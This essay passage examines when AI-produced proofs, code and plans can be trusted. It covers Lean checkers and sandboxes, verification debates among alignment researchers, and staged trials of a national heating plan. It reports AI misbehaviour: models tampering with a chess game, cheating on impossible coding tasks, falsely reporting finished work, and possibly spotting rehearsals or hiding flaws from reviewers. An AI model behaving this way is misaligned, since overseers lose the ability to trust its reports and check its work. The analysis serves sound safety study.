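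A malicious proof could exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, or it could attack the computer, because a Lean file can run commands as it compiles. When Anthropic sent Xena's author a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put it in a sandbox, an isolated part of his machine, because AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files. The machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores.

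A tool called Comparator guards against both the attack on the computer and a misleading statement. A person writes the statement in a separate file that the prover can't alter. Comparator compiles the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it as data that can't run commands. Outside the sandbox, the kernel checks the exported proof, and Comparator confirms that the proof establishes the statement the person wrote. According to Reservoir, an index of Lean software, a pass also guarantees that the proof uses only axioms the person allowed. These guarantees depend on the sandbox being secure.

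Bugs in the kernel became a more serious concern in 2026. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, De Moura (2026) writes that AI agents are very effective at finding them. Lean, which he created, now comes with four additional checkers, so a false proof would probably have to exploit a different bug in each. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. Another, con-ron, is a version of con-leche in a different programming language, which guards against faults in Lean's compiler.

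Claude wrote con-leche and the proof about it, under heavy supervision by the programmer Joachim Breitner. Sutherland and Rubinstein (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*) both used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run their checks on the Riemann proof. So the producer helped to build and run some of the tests. The tests seem to depend only slightly on the producer, though, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and a separately written checker, nanoda, accepted the whole Riemann proof in about 28 minutes. Dozens of people also compiled the library and obtained identical exports.

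Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. This record is reassuring but short, and mathematicians who use several checkers don't have to rely on it.

### Which of the new proofs people have read

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about how hard certain calculations are. One such calculation is the permanent of a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Determinants are quick to compute even for large tables, but the new theorem implies that permanents are not, because the number of additions and multiplications they require grows faster than any fixed power of the number of rows.

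Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the two papers prove slightly different bounds. In both, the number of operations is at least n raised to a power that grows with n. That power grows in proportion to the cube root of the logarithm of n in Anthropic's bound, and to the fourth root of the logarithm in OpenAI's. Either bound settles the conjecture. Both papers came with Lean proofs, and Aaronson, a complexity theorist, says these certify the papers well beyond what a journal would normally demand. Three days later, Zhang (2026) reported in China's *Science and Technology Daily* that no mathematician had yet fully checked Anthropic's proof by hand.

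Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem on 2 December. When a ball rotates about an axis, every point on the axis stays on the axis. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space similarly maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero subspace and the whole space. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace. The paper is five pages long, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026).

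| Result | Check by computer | Reading by people |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Several checkers accepted the Lean proof | Nobody has read it all |
| VP ≠ VNP | Both companies published Lean proofs | No complete check of Anthropic's by 26 November |
| Invariant subspace problem | Proof checkers accepted a formal version | Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument |

A problem can therefore be very hard for humans and still have an answer they can check. Aaronson gives another example, a faster algorithm for connecting all the points of a network with the shortest total length of links. Its main ideas came from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the three human authors carefully verified them before simplifying them. The Riemann proof is far harder to check. Rubinstein has posted a 265-page draft guide to it, written with help from three AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to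 13 other statements but doesn't fully prove any of them.

A true theorem can do harm when it becomes public. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Anthropic had found an attack on one little-used encryption algorithm. The attack would need a quantum computer with more quantum bits than the known universe has atoms, but over the Thanksgiving weekend of 2026, rumours spread that the company had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break encryption systems throughout the world. Lean would certify a correct factoring method as readily as any other theorem, even if the method was dangerous. A mathematician can use Lean's kernel to check that a result is true, but she still has to foresee what people might do with it before deciding whether to publish.

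### Proofs about programs

Programs raise this difficulty more often than theorems do, because people run them. A proof can show that a program has some property for every possible input, which testing can't do when there are too many inputs to try. De Moura's talk *Lean* (2026) describes a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving that rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean, passed its tests and then proved the new code correct for every input.

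"Correct" in such a proof means that the program has the properties somebody wrote down. For a compression program, one obvious property is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. A program that left every file unchanged would also have this property, even though it would save no space.

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a far larger project by Anthropic and its partner Theorem. Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are code that other programs use. It sometimes had to patch bugs before a property held. This kind of work used to be extremely slow, and experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of a small operating system.

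One of the new results is a proof that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error, which happens when a program uses memory it shouldn't. Attackers often exploit such errors, so the result is useful. But the proof covers only programs that do one thing at a time, and only inputs up to a set size. Using the library in a program that runs several tasks at once would require another proof. So would showing that the library's answers are right, since a program can return the wrong number without misusing memory.

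If the producer is honest, a gap like this will do harm only by bad luck, as when the evolved circuit became a radio. An adversarial producer could write a library that never has a memory error but still sends users' passwords to a stranger. Anthropic's project left less room for this because most of the code already existed and Claude was mainly proving things about it. When a model writes the whole program, users can ask for a proof that it doesn't leak passwords only if they have thought of that risk.

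### Security exercises on a faulty network

AI companies test whether their models can break into computers, partly to learn how dangerous the models would be if criminals used them. They usually run these tests on practice machines that are not connected to any real systems. The model can attack anything it finds there without hurting anyone, so the exercise looks like a closed domain.

Suppose someone accidentally leaves the practice machines connected to the internet, while the instructions still describe everything the model can reach as a simulation. By acting on those instructions, the model could break into a stranger's computer without any hostile aim, during an exercise that everyone believed was closed.

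A chess engine would be harmless on the same faulty network, because it would still only output chess moves. The language models that tampered with a chess game showed on a small scale that a general-purpose model isn't limited to the moves of the game. When the task is narrow but the model isn't, the people who set up the task have to keep the domain closed, and they can make mistakes. The chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of exercises. If one setup in 100 has such a fault, and the faults are independent, a company that runs 100 setups has a 63 per cent chance of at least one.

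A faulty barrier is also more dangerous in a security exercise than in mathematics. A proof can stay on a disk until several checkers have approved it, and a bad proof does nothing in the meantime. In an exercise, the model's commands take effect as soon as it issues them. Unless someone reviews each command first, the barrier around the practice machines is the main protection. Even a human reviewer might well approve the attacks if they also believed the exercise was a simulation.

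### Work without a mechanical check

Yudkowsky's warning about the methods behind the Riemann proof, which Mowshowitz quotes, covers only work that people can definitely test. Much ordinary work can't be tested that way. For example, no program can decide whether a research report addresses the right question or emphasizes the findings that matter.

Some of the remaining work on the Riemann hypothesis is of this kind. The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to mathematicians explaining the new ideas in the proof, which is the purpose of Rubinstein's draft guide. Lean can check a step in the guide once someone has translated it into code, but not whether the guide picks out the right ideas or explains them clearly.

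Asking an AI model to grade its own research report isn't an independent test. AlphaFold also estimates the accuracy of its own predictions, but biologists can check those estimates against thousands of laboratory structures, and nobody has a comparable archive of correct research reports.

Readers can still judge such reports by inspection as long as they know the subject better than the model does and can see what is missing. If a model comes to know more than they do, they will find it harder to recognize a bad report, and they won't be able to use Lean to check it.

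## Whether high-stakes plans in the open world can be made like the safe cases

A government that receives an AI's plan for its economy is like the reader of a research report on a subject the reader barely knows, except that a bad plan could ruin millions of people. The plan might still be safe to follow if it shared enough of the features that protect chess players, biologists and mathematicians. The familiar cases combine these features in different ways:

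| Case | Closed domain | Independent test before reliance | Relevant track record | Bounded and reversible loss | Producer without strategic awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine's move | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Predicted protein structure | Mostly | Available, rarely used | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chip layout | Mostly | Yes | Some | Bounded, but not reversible | Yes |
| Formal proof by a general-purpose model | Yes | Yes | Short | Yes | Unknown |
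| Drug candidate | No | Yes, in stages | Little | For society, but not for each patient | Yes |
| Company strategy | No | Partial | Short | Usually bounded | Unlikely |
| Plan to transform a country's economy or defences | No | Very little | None | No | Unlikely |

Some of these entries are debatable. A predicted structure is only a list of coordinates, but biologists act on it in a laboratory, where more can go wrong. A company can try a strategy in one city first, and if it goes bankrupt, its owners usually lose no more than they invested. The last column depends partly on the task. A program that plans an economy has to predict how people will respond to taxes and prices, and one that plans a country's defences has to outwit opponents. A system that can do either probably also has some information about the officials who will read its plan.

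### Each feature on its own

Each of the five features is missing from at least one safe use and present in at least one unsafe use, so none of them is necessary or sufficient for safety.

Doctors can safely prescribe a well-tested drug even though the human body is not a closed domain. Closing a domain limits the kinds of harm more reliably than the amount. Poker is a closed domain because its rules determine everything a bet can do, but someone who lets a bad poker program bet their life savings can lose them all.

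A chess player is safe even though she can't test a move before she plays it. Chlorofluorocarbons did well in tests but later damaged the ozone layer. In 1930 the chemist Thomas Midgley showed that one of them was neither poisonous nor flammable by inhaling a lungful and blowing out a candle with it. His demonstration was sound, but it didn't test for effects on the ozone layer.

A proof that Lean's kernel accepts is just as good if its author has never proved anything before, so a track record isn't necessary. It isn't enough either, since KataGo had an excellent record at Go but would probably have lost to an opponent who knew the ring attack.

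Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider, a few people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The physicists were still right to go ahead, partly because cosmic rays have been causing more energetic collisions in the Earth's atmosphere for billions of years without destroying it. A few thousand uses of an AI without incident provide far less assurance. Small losses can also be dangerous if they recur. A program that can steal at most $50,000 per contract can steal $10 million if it handles 200 contracts a year.

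Mathematicians rely on proofs by Claude, even though it may well have some strategic awareness. A finance ministry can set a disastrous budget because somebody mistyped a formula in a spreadsheet, which has no strategic awareness.

### Which features can replace one another

An independent test can replace both a track record and knowledge of the producer if it would reveal the harms people care about. Lean's kernel is such a test for proofs. Without such a test, people can rely on a track record, as they do for chess moves, but only if the next use resembles the earlier ones and the producer won't behave differently when more is at stake. A track record is therefore much more useful when the producer has no strategic awareness.

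A low limit on the total loss can replace all the other features. People try a restaurant a stranger recommends because the worst likely result is a bad dinner. A closed domain helps mainly because it makes other protections easier to provide. When engineers know everything a chip layout can affect, they can test for all of it and work out how much would be lost if it failed.

A plan to transform a country can't be adequately tested, doesn't come from a system with a relevant track record and stable behaviour, and has no limit on the losses if it fails. A good enough test, track record or limit on losses could by itself make it reasonable to follow the plan. A company strategy falls between this and the safe cases. The company's owners can often try the strategy on a small scale first, and if it still fails, bankruptcy law protects them better than their understanding of the strategy does.

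Yudkowsky and Christiano could both accept that the last row describes the current situation, but they disagree about how much of it people can change.

### Checking is easier than inventing

Christiano claimed in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that verification is much easier than generation in virtually every field of research and development. When a reader asked for examples, he said that a mediocre computer scientist can recognize an important new idea without being able to come up with one, and that it is easier to check that quantum mechanics explains what physicists observe than to invent it. He also said it is easier to check that software is good than to write it, if you can use the software, ask for clear explanations and have the programmer write good tests. He thought the claim was obvious for a graphics processor or quantum computer that you can experiment on, and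 almost certainly true even if you had to judge the design and the manufacturing process. He extended it, with less objective evidence, to philosophy and predictions about the future.

Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that a sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. He adds that a team of engineers needs years to write the code for a site like Instagram, while anyone can quickly see whether the site works. But that quick look only shows whether the photographs load. An expert needs much longer to find out whether the site leaks its users' passwords.

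Most of these examples are better evidence for independent tests than for reading. Christiano's claim is also about whether checking a plan is easier than devising it, but safety depends on whether people can check it well enough in the time they have. If human experts would need 1,000 years to devise a plan and 100 years to check it, checking is ten times easier, but a government that has to decide within a year still can't do it.

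A reader of Christiano's post mentioned Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem, which mathematicians generally accepted for eleven years before someone found the flaw. Once they had seen the flaw, they could recognize it. Christiano accepts that finding a security hole in a program can be extremely hard, but he relies on it usually being easy to confirm one that somebody has pointed out. People could therefore have some AI systems look for flaws in other systems' work, and check only the flaws they report.

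Wentworth doubted that this would be enough. Christiano had asked for an example of a security hole that people couldn't confirm even after an explanation. Wentworth replied that people would rarely notice such cases if they existed, so the lack of examples is weak evidence. He also suggested that juries often reach bad verdicts because they can't tell which lawyer has found the real problem in the other's argument. Another reader answered that juries might be unreliable for other reasons. The more serious difficulty is that officials can check a flaw that an AI critic shows them, but if it reports none, they have to decide whether it looked hard enough and was honest about what it found.

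Christiano also pointed out that people can refuse work that is hard to check. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receive one that measures 6.0000001 inches, you can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler. A minister could likewise send back any plan she can't follow and ask for a plainer one. This is practical, but she would have to give up every plan whose advantage depends on something she can't check. Yudkowsky thinks those include all the plans powerful enough to matter most. An adversarial producer would also try to make a harmful plan look plain.

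### An air conditioner that its buyers liked

Wentworth's best-known example of a hidden flaw is a portable air conditioner. In *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (Wentworth, 2022), he describes finding a new model on Amazon with an average rating of 4.7 out of 5. It took air from the room, heated some of it and blew that part out of the window through a hose. Outside air, which is normally hot when people use an air conditioner, then leaked into the house to replace it. A second hose would have avoided this by drawing the air for the hot side from outdoors. Only 4 of the 104 reviews gave one star, and Wentworth found none that mentioned the problem.

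He concluded that companies fix the problems their customers notice and leave the rest. Regulators don't help if they miss the same problems, and waiting a few years doesn't make anyone notice them. He expected the same with AI, where the dangerous flaws would be the ones people can't see.

Christiano replied that the single hose made the machine only about 25 to 30 per cent less efficient, and that many buyers might sensibly accept this for convenience. He also thought that official efficiency ratings already took the leaking air into account. Wentworth looked up the US Department of Energy's method and found that about 80 per cent of the rating came from conditions in which the outdoor air was only 3°F warmer than the indoor air, so the leak would hardly matter. Christiano agreed that the ratings were too generous to single-hose machines but kept his estimate.

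Wentworth then tested his own air conditioner, as he reports in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*. He made a second hose out of cardboard, hung thermometers around the room and compared the indoor and outdoor temperatures. He had predicted that the second hose would increase the difference by at least 50 per cent, and probably by about 100 per cent. Christiano had predicted 33 to 43 per cent. The difference increased by 10 per cent with the fan on low and 19 per cent with it on high.

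Both predictions were wrong, mostly because of the measure Wentworth had chosen. Even with the machine off, the room stayed much cooler than the air outside, probably because the neighbouring rooms were cool. Compared with its temperature with the machine off, the room was 2.6°F cooler with one hose and 5.1°F cooler with two, about the factor of two he had expected. He had not planned this comparison and warned readers to be suspicious of it.

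A reader who had designed consumer products objected that the one-hose air conditioner had done its job, since it had cooled the room to about 66°F on a hot day, and that people could already buy a two-hose model if they wanted one. Wentworth answered that a second hose would add at most about $20 to a $300 to $500 machine, and that buyers would pay this if they understood the difference. The designer is right that buyers want more than efficiency, but that doesn't show they knew what they were giving up.

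The air conditioner example is only moderately good evidence about plans. Anyone with thermometers and a free day could have tested the machine, but most buyers didn't because little was at stake. A government would presumably take more trouble over its economy. But Wentworth knew exactly which flaw he was looking for and still chose a measure that mostly missed it. He found this out because he had also taken readings with the machine switched off, and he could have repeated the experiment the next day.

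His claim that waiting doesn't help is too strong. People who bought refrigerators never noticed the damage to the ozone layer, but chemists did, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase out many of the chemicals responsible. That was more than fifty years after manufacturers introduced them. Experts can find hidden problems if they keep looking and the damage is slow enough.

Another of Wentworth's arguments applies more directly to plans. A buyer might want to know which refrigerator is best by her own long-term values. Even if an AI gave her a mathematical proof that one model was best, she couldn't check whether its assumptions described her values correctly. A country likewise has no complete written statement of what it wants from its economy over the next forty years. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) similarly argues that many important tasks are hard to formalize.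 It also argues that people would have to trust an AI whose formal proof was too long to read. That is wrong about Lean proofs, because Lean's kernel can check a proof that nobody has read, but the kernel can't determine what a country should want.

### Work that people can test and work they can only discuss

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith tried to identify which kinds of research people can judge well enough to hand over to AI. Alignment research, which is work on making AI systems do what people intend, is relevant here because a method for controlling a far more capable AI is itself a high-stakes plan.

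Carlsmith thinks work is easiest to judge when it aims to improve a number, such as how accurately a model predicts text. Biology and physics involve more judgement, but experiments keep correcting mistaken ideas. He groups mathematics with these sciences because its methods of checking are so strong. Philosophy and predictions about the distant future are much harder to judge, because people have to decide by thinking and arguing, without seeing the answer. He calls this conceptual research, and he thinks people have a fairly poor record of judging it.

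He classifies work by how people can evaluate it, not by how much thought it required. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual achievement, but he doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions. He counts a forecast for 2066 as conceptual research, even though people will know in 2066 whether it was right.

By this standard, a plan for an economy would contain work of every kind. Engineers could test a new power cable, and accountants could check the arithmetic. But Carlsmith notes that economists often can't run controlled experiments. People may not know for years whether even a business strategy has made money, and each strategy gives them only one result to learn from. Someone who had to approve the whole plan this month would rely heavily on discussion.

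Carlsmith proposes automating the testable research first and using it to find better ways of judging the rest. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could arrive at those results with the AI's help. They could also build a simulated society, have people and AI systems argue about which policy would work best there, and run the simulation to find out. These experiments are useful, but a method that works in a simulated society may fail in a real one. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of average online workers could judge new string theory research, even with the task broken into small pieces.

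Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are more worried about the transition that Carlsmith describes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that it could fail even if the AIs doing the research have no hidden aims. Scientists once believed in the ether, a substance that supposedly carried light waves, until experiments and a better theory led them to give it up. That mistake did little harm, but if people wrongly conclude that a powerful AI is safe, they may release it before anyone discovers the error.

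Training can also make the remaining mistakes harder to find, because an AI rewarded for work that human reviewers approve learns to avoid only the errors they notice. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests from spring 2026 that used impossible coding tasks. By default, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported in 29 per cent of samples that it had finished. Bowkis and colleagues think people can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but expect this to become more difficult as tasks get harder.

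Soares has said that a completely successful review would tell the reviewers so precisely what the AI was going to do that its motives would no longer matter. Lean achieves this for the correctness of a proof, but Soares doubts that anyone could do it for a plan to end the danger from AI. He imagines a plan in the form of an enormous string of instructions. When people decode it, they find designs for DNA that supposedly makes a protein factory, which would then build other machines. They would struggle to confirm that the DNA does this and nothing else.

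An honest plan might also leave most decisions until the AI had seen the results of its experiments. Soares raised the same difficulty about cancer research. Anyone who approved such a plan would be relying on how the AI will think then. Soares considers whether people could instead be confident because they understand the AI's thinking or have seen it succeed at very similar tasks. He is pessimistic about both, but least pessimistic about understanding its thinking. He has been unable to think of a powerful enough plan that people could rehearse safely, and he expects a capable AI to recognize a rehearsal.

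His objection is strongest when people must approve everything at the start. They could instead approve one step, see what happens and decide about the next. Christiano expects AI to carry out large technical projects in roughly this way, by combining skills it learned on smaller tasks with quick feedback. *The Open Agency Model* (Drexler, 2023) similarly proposes that some AI systems suggest plans, others criticize them, and others carry out limited tasks that people can oversee.

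### One plan in four stages

Suppose an AI proposes to switch all the heating in a country of 10 million homes from gas to electricity. The government divides the plan into stages:

| Stage | Trial | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Change electricity prices every half-hour | 10,000 homes for a year | Return to a fixed price |
| Install heat pumps that wait for cheap electricity | 10,000 homes for three winters | Restart the old gas boilers |
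| Turn off the gas | One town for a winter | Turn it back on |
| Remove the pipes and fill in the gas stores | None | Impossible |

The trials add much of what the original plan lacked. If a fault in the heat pumps leaves people without heating, it affects 10,000 homes instead of 10 million, and engineers can restart the boilers. Suppose one stage in ten has a serious fault and a trial reveals nine in ten such faults. The chance that an approved stage has a serious fault then falls from 10 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. The government also learns how people respond to the new prices before it orders any heat pumps, so nobody has to foresee every response at the start.

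Officials don't need to understand why the AI chose these stages, but the people who run the trials must not depend on the AI for their measurements, and the trials must be contained. For example, the heat pumps in the trial homes mustn't share a control system with the country's power stations, just as a security exercise mustn't run on a network that is still connected to the internet.

Stages that work separately can still fail together. Suppose each heat pump uses 2 kilowatts and starts when electricity is cheapest. In the trial, 10,000 of them start at the same time and draw 20 megawatts, too little to have much effect on a national grid. When all 10 million homes have one, they draw 20 gigawatts, about as much as 20 large nuclear reactors produce. This overloads the grid during the cheapest half-hour and may cause a national blackout. Even accurate measurements of the trial would not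 show this effect, because the trial was too small.

The government could expand the trial tenfold at a time. At 1 million homes the surge would be 2 gigawatts, and the grid's operators would probably notice it. The government could also test each new stage in places that already have the earlier ones. A plan with ten stages has 1,013 possible combinations of two or more, but only nine will occur if the government introduces the stages in a fixed order. Careful staging can therefore deal with many interactions, but it takes years, and a government in a hurry may skip some trials. Staging also can't cover every interaction with events outside the plan, such as a war that cuts off imported electricity.

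The assessments of the stages may also share an error. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten research papers that all seem to show an AI is safe but rest on the same doubtful assumption. In the heating plan, four teams might each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a fault. If their mistakes are independent, all four will miss it one time in 10,000. If the mistakes all come from a model of electricity demand that the teams share, all four will miss it one time in ten. The government could get the same kind of false confidence by having several copies of one AI review the plan.

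Delayed effects are harder to deal with. Suppose the heat pumps fail only in extremely cold winters, which come once in twenty years on average. Three winters of testing would have an 86 per cent chance of missing the failure, and the government would need 59 winters for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Engineers can test a heat pump in a cold chamber instead, but only if they have thought of extreme cold. An adversarial planner would look for a weakness that nobody had thought to test for and that would appear after the trials ended.

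The government can't trial the last stage because it can't restore a gas store once it has filled it in. The earlier results are some evidence that people no longer need the gas, but they come from a country that could still turn it back on. The safest choice is to skip this stage and pay to maintain the pipes. Even then, the other stages become harder to undo over time. After fifteen years people will have scrapped their boilers and many gas engineers will have retired, so the country may be unable to go back even though nobody decided to make the change permanent.

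Plans for a country's defences are harder to divide up. A general can rehearse moving troops, but not a real enemy's response to a surprise attack. *IFPV* (2026) uses simulations to test military plans written by AI. It warns that a weak validator, the part of the system that tests the plans, may overestimate fragile ones. It compares several validators on the same plans, and avoids having the model GLM-5 test its own. Weak plans written by the model Qwen3-Max-Thinking succeeded against the strongest validator only 4 per cent of the time in the easy setting and 1.33 per cent in the difficult one. Stronger simulated tests are better, but a plan that survives them may still fail against an enemy who does something the simulation left out.

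A government can give up the irreversible stage of the heating plan and keep most of the benefit. But Yudkowsky and Soares think that preventing an AI catastrophe requires a single act too powerful to rehearse safely. If they are right, any plan that people can safely test will be too weak to prevent the catastrophe. Christiano thinks the idea of such an act is misguided, and expects AI to reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as better alignment research and convincing demonstrations of what could go wrong. In that case, people can decline most plans that they can't test in stages and still make progress.
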